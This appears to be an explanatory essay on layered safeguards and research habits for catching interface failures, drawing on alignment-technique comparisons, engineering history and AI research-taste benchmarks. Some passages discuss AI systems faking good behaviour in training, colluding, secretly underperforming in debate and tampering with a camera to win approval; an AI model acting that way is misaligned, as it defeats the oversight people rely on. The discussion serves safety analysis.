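| Condition | Human feedback | AI feedback | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering | Scientist AI | Iterated amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers will not accept the cost of safety | No | No | No | Unclear | No | Yes | Yes |
| Abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear | No |
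| Systems learn early to fake good behaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Systems collude with each other | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear | No |
| Training on a narrow task causes broad misbehaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Judging work is hardly easier than doing it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Good behaviour in training does not carry over to use | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

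The three techniques on the left are the cheapest to add to current methods, but they have almost the same weaknesses, so using all three would add little protection against the conditions in the table. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have fewer weaknesses but would cost developers much more. Debate and representation engineering look like a good pair because the only definite weakness they share is in the last row. Dung and Mai therefore want more research on combining them, though nobody knows yet whether debate will fit into the usual way of training large models.

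These entries are the judgements of two researchers, Dung and Mai, who call their analysis exploratory. Some entries are doubtful. They write that systems trained by iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but their table marks both as "no". The "no" for debate and faked behaviour relies on theorems about debaters who play well, but the debate safety case depends on the assumption that neither debater is secretly holding back. If that assumption fails, deception could defeat both members of the promising pair.

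A yes-or-no table also can't give a joint failure rate. Two techniques vulnerable to sudden jumps in ability might fail at different sizes of jump, and two with no weakness in common might still fail together for a reason not in the table. The table is more useful for showing where to look for joint failures, and it is strong evidence against counting human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training as three separate layers.

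### What imperfect layers are worth

Even so, three safeguards with some common failures are much better than one. In the first example, one safeguard alone would miss 10%, while three with a common cause of failure have a joint miss rate of 1.1%. It would be a mistake to report the 0.1% calculated by assuming independence, but rejecting the extra layers because they are not fully independent would mean giving up a ninefold reduction in misses.

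*The solution to alignment is many not one* (2023) makes this case for AI and acknowledges that independence is probably its weakest assumption, since a powerful enough system might break every defence at once. The essay answers that the system would not know exactly which defences it faced. This secrecy is worth having, but it would be hard to maintain if AI agents had helped to design the defences.

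An opponent who can choose when to attack can also succeed more often than the overall miss rate implies. In the example with hard and easy attacks, 2.5% of attacks got past all three safeguards, but someone who knew which attacks were hard would use only those, and one in eight would get through. Adding layers can also weaken each one if the people or agents in charge of it rely on the others, as happened in the AI teams whose members checked less.

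Developers can estimate how often safeguards fail together by testing them on the same cases. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) sets out a way to do this for programs written by AI, and applies it to twelve models, 224 problems and five programming languages. But an estimate may hold only for conditions like those of the test. Before the 2008 financial crisis, analysts used data from years in which house prices had only risen to estimate how often home loans would default together. When prices fell across the country, far more loans defaulted at once than the estimates had implied.

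Deliberate variety can make joint failures less likely, but only if it changes whatever causes them. Ron and colleagues varied the programming language and the AI model, and versions that differed in both still failed on exactly the same inputs, because neither change corrected the misunderstanding about circles. Knight and Leveson noted that hardware designers look for common causes of failure and change the designs to remove them, rather than relying on chance to make backup parts different. One earlier software team had two specifications written independently and compared them before any programming began, which exposed mistakes that would otherwise have ended up in every version.

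Stopping when programs disagree can also be safer than taking a majority vote. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway that ran two separate programs to control its signals and turned the lights red whenever the results differed. An accident then required both programs to make the same mistake, whereas in a vote among three, two faulty programs can outvote a correct one. This works for trains because a stationary train is usually safe. An AI company can similarly delay releasing a system when two kinds of evidence disagree, but the comparison doesn't help if both kinds rest on the same false assumption.

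## Which research habits catch interface failures early?

The Swedish railway's two signalling programs could expose a mistake only after both teams had finished. Researchers can look for false assumptions much earlier, sometimes before any work has begun. Most advice on how to do this comes from people describing what worked for them, and few of the habits they recommend have had their effects measured.

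| Habit | Failure it can catch | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| List what each module needs and who supplies it | A need that nobody has agreed to meet | A few hours | Case histories |
| Start with the work that could end the project soonest | Months of work around an impossible part | Rough guesses at times and chances | Arithmetic and personal experience |
| Search for a story in which the plan fails | An assumption that is false in some plausible case | Thinking time | Personal experience |
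| Join crude versions of the parts early | Parts that work separately but fail together | A build that the team may have to discard | Case histories |
| Name an owner for each interface | A warning that nobody has to act on | Part of someone's time | Case histories and experiments with AI agents |
| Imagine that the project has already failed | Doubts that people keep to themselves | A short meeting | Experiments on how many reasons people give and how confident they feel |

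### Three questions to ask of a plan

The cheapest habit needs only paper. Someone who understands the whole plan goes through it one module at a time and asks:

1. What does this module need, and who will supply it?
2. If every other module delivered what it promised, would the goal follow? If not, what would still be missing?
3. If this module alone succeeded, what would become easier?

The answer to the second question should be only the module's promised result. If the goal would follow without the module, the plan does not need it. If anything else is missing, the plan has a gap. The third question is meant to identify modules that somebody could finish without bringing the goal any closer.

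Suppose a medical charity wants to prevent kidney failure from a disease that damages the kidneys for about fifteen years before causing symptoms. The charity doesn't want to wait fifteen years to find out whether a drug works. Patients have an unusually high level of a certain protein in their blood, so the charity decides to look for a drug that lowers the protein and to judge it by the protein level after two years. It funds four teams to do the work.

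| Team | Promises | Needs | Supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood test | A measurement of the protein to within 2% | Blood from known patients | Hospital collections |
| Drug | A safe compound that halves the protein | A reliable measurement | Blood test team |
| Screening | 600 patients without symptoms | A test cheap enough for mass use | Blood test team, which has promised accuracy but not a price |
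| Trial | A verdict within two years on whether the drug protects the kidneys | The drug | Drug team |
| | | The patients | Screening team |
| | | Evidence that lowering the protein protects the kidneys | Nobody |

The two teams have an ordinary misunderstanding about the price. If one adult in a thousand has the disease, the screening team must test about 600,000 people to find 600 patients, which costs £120 million at £200 a test and £3 million at £5. The teams can discuss this now, while the blood test team can still choose a cheaper method. The last row is more serious, because no team can fill it by doing its own job better.

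The second question shows why. Suppose the test, the drug and the screening have all succeeded, and the trial team is about to begin. The team has promised to determine whether the drug helps the kidneys, but it will measure only the protein. If the protein causes the damage, measuring it may be enough. But if damaged kidneys release the protein, a drug could halve the protein level while the kidneys kept failing. The charity therefore limits the trial team's promise to what the team can measure, and adds a fifth module to show that lowering the protein slows the damage.

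One way to catch the problem early is to assume that the other four modules have succeeded and check what is still missing. The obvious way to supply the fifth is to treat patients and wait fifteen years, which is the study the charity wanted to avoid, so the original plan had only moved the problem into the fifth module. Heart specialists met a real case in 1989, when a large American trial tested drugs known to suppress irregular heartbeats after a heart attack. Many doctors had assumed that fewer irregular beats would mean fewer deaths, but more patients died on two of the drugs than on a placebo.

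The third question helps to put the modules in order. If only the screening team succeeds, the charity has 600 patients and nothing to offer them. If only the blood test team succeeds, the drug and screening teams can both work faster. The fifth claim had no team, although settling it would affect every team and mattered most to them. If the claim is true, a two-year trial is enough. If it is false, the drug team needs a new target and the trial team needs a new measurement.

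The charity can now look for cheaper evidence. Suppose some people inherit a gene variant that keeps their levels of the protein low for life. If they suffer kidney failure from the disease as often as other people, the protein probably does not cause it. A geneticist could make the comparison from existing medical records in about three months. A favourable result would not settle the question, because having low levels of the protein for life is different from lowering them at fifty. In its revised plan, the charity pays for the genetic study first and holds back most of the money for the drug and the screening until the result is in. It also follows some of the trial patients for the full fifteen years.

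Asking these questions would take the charity perhaps an afternoon, plus an hour of each team's time. Doing so uncovers only the assumptions that somebody thinks of, and it does not test whether each team can check its own work. The evidence for this method comes from cases without a comparison group, such as the A-7E aircraft's software and the debate safety case. Somebody must also compare each entry in the list with what the supplier delivers, as the loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter showed.

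### What to do first

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, used to begin projects with the easy parts. He often then hit a fundamental obstacle in the hard part and had to scrap the plan and most of the finished work. He now treats research as a series of decisions with uncertain results, and starts with the task that gives the most information per unit of time.

Suppose a project needs two tasks. Task A takes 4 weeks and succeeds 90% of the time. Task B takes 1 week and succeeds 30% of the time. The researcher learns whether a task has failed only at the end of it, and gives up the project if it has. The average time spent is:

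- starting with B: 1 + 0.3 × 4 = 2.2 weeks
- starting with A: 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 4.9 weeks

In either order, a project has a 27% chance of success and takes five weeks if it succeeds. Starting with B only reduces the time spent on failed projects, but that matters because most projects fail. Someone who worked through many such projects would have a success about every 8 weeks by starting with B, and about every 18 weeks by starting with A.

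The best first task is the one with the highest chance of failure per week of work. This ratio is 0.7 for B and 0.025 for A, so B should come first. Sorting tasks by this ratio gives the best order for any number of tasks, as long as their results are independent, because in any other order the researcher could save time by swapping two neighbouring tasks. Steinhardt thought that with more than two tasks, this calculation would require comparing every possible order, but the swapping argument makes that unnecessary. Steinhardt's own rule for longer lists differs slightly because it assumes that a failure can show up at any moment during a task.

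Hard tasks do not always come first. In one of Steinhardt's examples, an easy task takes 30 minutes and succeeds 90% of the time, and a hard one takes 4 hours and succeeds 40% of the time. The hard task is six times as likely to fail but takes eight times as long, so it is slightly better to start with the easy one. (His other rule slightly favours the hard one, so in a case this close the order hardly matters.)

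In a divided project, two people can do A and B at the same time. If the person doing A is told when B fails after a week, and stops, the project uses 2.9 person-weeks on average. If they aren't told, it always uses five. Separate teams therefore need to pass on bad news quickly to benefit from Steinhardt's rule. The rule also sorts only the tasks on the list. The charity's first plan listed four, and none of them tested the claim most likely to end the project.

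Steinhardt goes further and recommends looking for a quick test of every part before completing any of them. Someone who needs a large dataset can download a few thousand examples and read some of them before building software to process the rest. To find out whether a three-component system is worth building, a researcher can replace a difficult component with a version that cheats, for instance by looking up the right answers. If the system still performs badly, nobody needs to build the real component. The flooded town's alarm team had in effect done this by testing on recorded river heights. Steinhardt warns against cheating on the component that is the main source of uncertainty, which for the town was the forecast.

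His evidence is mostly his own career. He made little progress for over a year before adopting this approach, and afterwards completed a project every four months on average, though he says other changes helped too. He expects it to at least double the productivity of people who don't already work this way, but nobody has tested that in a controlled comparison. He also says he made up the numbers in his examples and that nobody can estimate such chances accurately. This imprecision matters little for tasks as different as A and B, because even if B's chance of success were 90%, the same as A's, it would still be right to do the shorter task first.

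*Exploit or Explore?*, an economic study of how scientific laboratories choose what to work on, offers some indirect support. In its simulations, the laboratories would have produced substantially less work and received substantially fewer citations if they had not explored uncertain ideas. This suggests that gathering information is worth the effort, but the study does not test the order of tasks within one project.

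### Looking for the story in which a plan fails

Steinhardt tries to show early that his own ideas cannot work. He once spent months on several approaches to a problem before noticing that they were all failing for the same reason, which he could have seen within two weeks. Paul Christiano's main method, described in *My research methodology*, is similar. He alternates between proposing an algorithm for training an AI system safely and trying to think of a plausible story in which a system trained that way becomes badly misaligned. If he finds such a story, he changes the algorithm or looks for a different one.

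A concrete story of how a plan could fail can expose an interface assumption before anyone builds the system. Suppose a system shows people a predicted video of what each possible action would lead to, then takes the action they rate highest. It could find actions that make the video look good by interfering with the camera. This story exposes the plan's assumption that whatever happens in the world will show up in the video. The example of a large number whose factors nobody can find also exposed an interface assumption in debate.

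The story has to describe how something bad happens. One reader thought the second step might be too easy, since "nobody fully controls what a system learns" is an objection to any algorithm. Christiano replied that he wasn't looking for objections like this, because they don't describe a sequence of events. His requirement makes the method more useful to other people, who can argue about whether each event is plausible and what would prevent it.

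The method lets researchers work on simple or extreme imaginary cases without needing to know what future AI will look like. Christiano estimated a 25–50% chance of finding a strategy for which nobody could think of a plausible story of failure. If the search failed, he expected it to identify simple situations in which serious misalignment seems unavoidable, which would be worth knowing about.

One plausible story of failure is enough to reject a plan, so the method may discard plans that would probably have worked. That is reasonable for a system that could do great harm the first time it fails, but it is a poor rule for choosing a kidney drug. A flawed plan can also survive because nobody thought of the way it would fail. Christiano's 25–50% was the chance of finding something that *looks* as if it works. Nobody has measured how often the method finds real faults.

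### Joining parts before they are ready

Some faults are hard to foresee but show up as soon as the parts run together. Many programmers therefore start by building a crude version of the whole system, in which every part exists but works poorly. The town could have connected a very simple forecast to a list of ten telephone numbers in the first month. Each team might need only a few days to build its part of such a version, and could then run every later improvement within the whole system.

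NASA tried a much more expensive form of early joining with the Saturn V, the rocket that took astronauts to the Moon. Different companies built its three stages. Wernher von Braun's engineers planned to fly the first stage with dummy stages on top, then add the real ones in later flights as each stage was shown to work. In 1963 George Mueller, the new head of NASA's human spaceflight programme, ordered "all-up" testing instead, in which the first flight would use all three working stages and a working spacecraft. Two of his staff had just concluded that a first attempt to land on the Moon was unlikely before late 1971.

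The first Saturn V flew almost perfectly in November 1967. On the second flight, in April 1968, the second stage lost two of its five engines. The first failed because a thin hydrogen line to its igniter broke. The line had survived ground tests because the cold hydrogen liquefied the surrounding air, which damped the vibration of the line's flexible section. High above the Earth there was no air to liquefy. The rocket's control system then sent a command to close a valve on the failed engine, but somebody had crossed the wires, so the command shut down a healthy engine.

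A test of one engine could not have revealed the crossed wires, and ground tests had hidden the weakness in the line. Engineers fixed both faults, along with a violent oscillation in the first stage, and the third Saturn V carried three astronauts around the Moon in December 1968. Von Braun had been sceptical of the all-up plan but later gave it much of the credit for the 1969 landing.

The Soviet Union's Moon rocket, the N1, is a reason not to draw too much from this success. Its first stage had 30 engines, and its builders never fired the complete stage on the ground before launching it. All four N1s failed while the first stage was firing. Every Saturn V stage had gone through long ground tests before it flew, so all-up testing worked there as an addition to the tests of separate stages. The two programmes differed in money, management and much else, so comparing them can't show how much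 time all-up testing saved.

### The case against joining early

The first interface that teams choose to connect their parts can be hard to change. Suppose the town's teams link their systems in the first month by passing one predicted height per hour. A year later, the forecasters find that they can give a useful range of likely heights but no reliable single figure. By then the alarm, the staff training and the town's emergency rules are all designed for one number. The forecasters may therefore send the middle of the range, which discards the information the alarm needed most.

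Joining the parts early can therefore cause the mistake that Colfer and Baldwin call premature modularisation. Teams that adjust their parts to each other every week can also end up with errors that cancel, as the climate modellers did. And a crude version may work only because the team tried it on easy cases. The town, for example, would have learned nothing about floods from a trial on a dry day.

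In 1975 Fred Brooks advised programmers to plan to throw their first version away, which would make it safer to join parts early. Twenty years later he withdrew the advice as too simple, because it still assumed that a team would build one complete system and then another. He preferred to keep a crude system running and replace its parts gradually. This works well when people can change the interface along with the parts. When they can't, because the interface is a public standard or a contract with a supplier, it is better to treat the first version as an experiment. It should include the hardest case the team can manage, such as a recorded flood, because a crude version that fails on that case is more useful than a polished one that works only in easy conditions.

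### Grading connections and naming their owners

NASA grades a technology by its *technology readiness level*, from 1 for a basic principle to 9 for equipment that has worked in a real mission. Even when every component is at level 8 or 9, the grades don't show whether anyone has connected them. In the 2000s Brian Sauser and colleagues at the Stevens Institute of Technology proposed *integration readiness levels*, a similar scale for the connection between two components. At level 1 engineers have identified the interface, at level 3 the components are compatible enough to exchange something usable, at level 7 engineers have thoroughly tested the connection, and at level 9 it has worked in real missions.

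The scale makes a neglected connection visible with little effort. But Sauser and colleagues also proposed combining the two kinds of grade into one score for the system, which can hide the problem again. Suppose two components are both at level 9, but their connection is only at level 1. Dividing each grade by 9 gives 1 for the components and 1/9 for the connection. Here, each component's score is the average of its own grade and the connection's, (1 + 1/9)/2, or about 0.56. The system appears to be more than halfway to ready, although nobody has tried joining its parts. The grades also only give an order, so there is no reason to think that moving from 1 to 2 takes as much work as moving from 8 to 9. The lowest grade is more useful than the average for finding problems.

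Grading an interface doesn't ensure that anyone acts on the grade, so each important interface also needs a named owner. The owner keeps the written contract up to date, compares it with what the supplying module actually produces, and has the authority to stop work when the two disagree. The Mars orbiter's navigators noticed the odd thruster figures, but nobody was responsible for pursuing the discrepancy until it was explained. An owner might also have insisted on an explanation when two instruments contradicted the one that guided the polishing of Hubble's mirror.

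The best measured support for naming an owner comes from teams of AI agents that behaved more safely once they had a safety lead. The effect may not be as large in human teams. Owning an interface also takes time from other work. The Pratt & Whitney engine had 569 listed interfaces, so a separate owner for each would have been impractical, and even the 250 strong ones would have been too many for one person. It makes sense to begin with strong interfaces between teams that rarely talk, and with any assumption whose supplier is listed as "nobody".

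### Imagining that the project has failed

Teams often contain someone who doubts the plan but does not want to say so. The psychologist Gary Klein invented the *premortem* to make doubt easier to express. Before work starts, the leader tells the team to imagine that the project has failed badly. Everyone spends a few minutes writing down reasons for the failure, the team hears them one at a time, and the leader then looks for ways to strengthen the plan. An engineer who thinks nobody can supply the forecast can then say so without attacking the project.

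Practitioners like the method. McDermott (2023) took part as a new graduate in a premortem that Klein ran some twenty years earlier, and remembers feeling pressure to say something insightful. McDermott had long forgotten the details of the project but still remembered how the exercise got everyone talking. This is evidence that a premortem helps people to speak, but it doesn't show whether anything they say saves the project.

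The usual scientific support for the premortem is a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. According to *The premortem*, a chapter that reviews the evidence and calls the academic literature thin, people gave about 30% more reasons for an event when they imagined that it had certainly happened than when they considered that it might happen. The experiment did not measure whether those reasons were correct, although Klein writes in *Performing a Project Premortem* that it found that imagining an event has already happened "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%".

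Suppose a team would normally list ten reasons why its project might fail, and four of them are real dangers. With 30% more reasons, it lists thirteen. If the three new ones are all real, the team has found three dangers it would otherwise have missed. If none of them is, the list has only become longer, and the share of real dangers on it has fallen from 40% to 31%. Both outcomes fit what the experiment measured.

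*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports a later series of studies in which premortems reduced overconfidence but also made people more likely to blame the imagined failure on things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather, than on their own skill or effort. In a project divided among teams, each team could blame its neighbours. That may be useful if it leads someone to name a specific result that a neighbour might not deliver. For example, "the forecast was wrong during floods" is much more useful than "the other team was late". A leader could ask people to name the module and the failed assumption in each reason they give, although the studies did not test this.

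A premortem takes so little time that even a small benefit would justify it. Its purpose is to collect as many worries as possible from people who know different parts of the project. Christiano's search follows one story far enough to see whether it defeats the plan, so a team could use a premortem to find candidate stories for that search.

### Can anyone measure this kind of judgement?

All these habits depend on judgement about which assumptions are doubtful and which tasks are worth doing. Researchers call this *taste*. A laboratory that could measure taste could test whether premortems or written lists improve it, and whether AI systems have enough to plan research themselves.

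Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested how well AI models predict which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 135 proposals and recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The finished test has 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and had scored them at least two points apart.

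| Judge | Agreement with that researcher's preference |
|---|---|
| Other experienced researchers (estimated) | 77% |
| Best model, Claude Fable 5 | 60% |
| Weakest models | About 41% |
| Guessing | 50% |

With 92 pairs, guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%, so even the best model barely did better than chance. Its score rose from 48% to 60% when it could reason for longer, but most of the other models did not improve with longer reasoning. Some of the models' errors came from sensitivity to order, since reversing two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Others came from giving too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although both the models and the researchers had been instructed not to focus on this.

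Before discussion, researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time across judgements of every confidence level, barely above the 50% expected by chance. After discussion, they agreed on 68% of the judgements they felt strongly confident about. Discussing the judgements and keeping only the confident ones both seem to have been necessary, because discussion did not raise agreement on the less confident judgements. The 77% is higher still because the test kept only pairs with a large gap between the scores. It measures how often experts agree on the clearest cases, and they would agree less often on a typical choice between two plans.

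Baig and colleagues also analysed recordings of the discussions to find out why people had disagreed.

| Reason for the disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique will work in new conditions | 23% |
| Different weights for importance, novelty and ease | 21% |
| One researcher had misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher did not know of earlier work | 9% |
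| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal answered its question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

About a quarter of the disagreements come from a misreading or a missing reference, which a conversation can quickly fix. That figure modestly supports having two people go through a plan together after each has read it alone. The largest group of disagreements comes from differing expectations about facts, many of which are interface assumptions. If one researcher expects a technique to work in new conditions and another does not, a small experiment will help them more than further discussion.

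One reader of *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers had 90 minutes to score fifteen proposals and another 60 to discuss them, about ten minutes per proposal, and sometimes judged work outside their speciality. A more basic limit is that the test measures agreement, and experts who share a false assumption will agree with each other. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* has the same limit, because it compares research fellowship applicants' scores on an exercise in judging a research direction with how they fared in the fellowship's own rankings. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste*, from 2025, avoided expert opinion by ranking 38 papers by how quickly other papers cited them, but a paper can gather citations quickly because its subject is fashionable.

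Models seem to do better when the problem is fixed and experiments can show who was right. *TasteVal* (2026) had models and human experts direct experiments on set tasks, with the same time, computing power and AI programmer. The experts had relevant research experience, and each was paid to read about the field for 4 to 16 hours first. The best human attempt at each task served as the expert baseline. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, cite analyses that put AI's ability to direct its own research above a human expert baseline. In their own test, in political economy, the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

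An AI system with this mixture of abilities might run an excellent search for the charity's drug without asking whether the protein causes the disease. To test for that weakness, researchers could collect the original plans of finished projects, some of which failed at integration, and ask people or models to name the assumption in each plan most likely to fail. They could then check the answers against what happened, rather than relying on agreement. The people and models must not already know how the projects ended, which would be easier to ensure for the many ordinary projects that nobody has written about than for a famous rocket.
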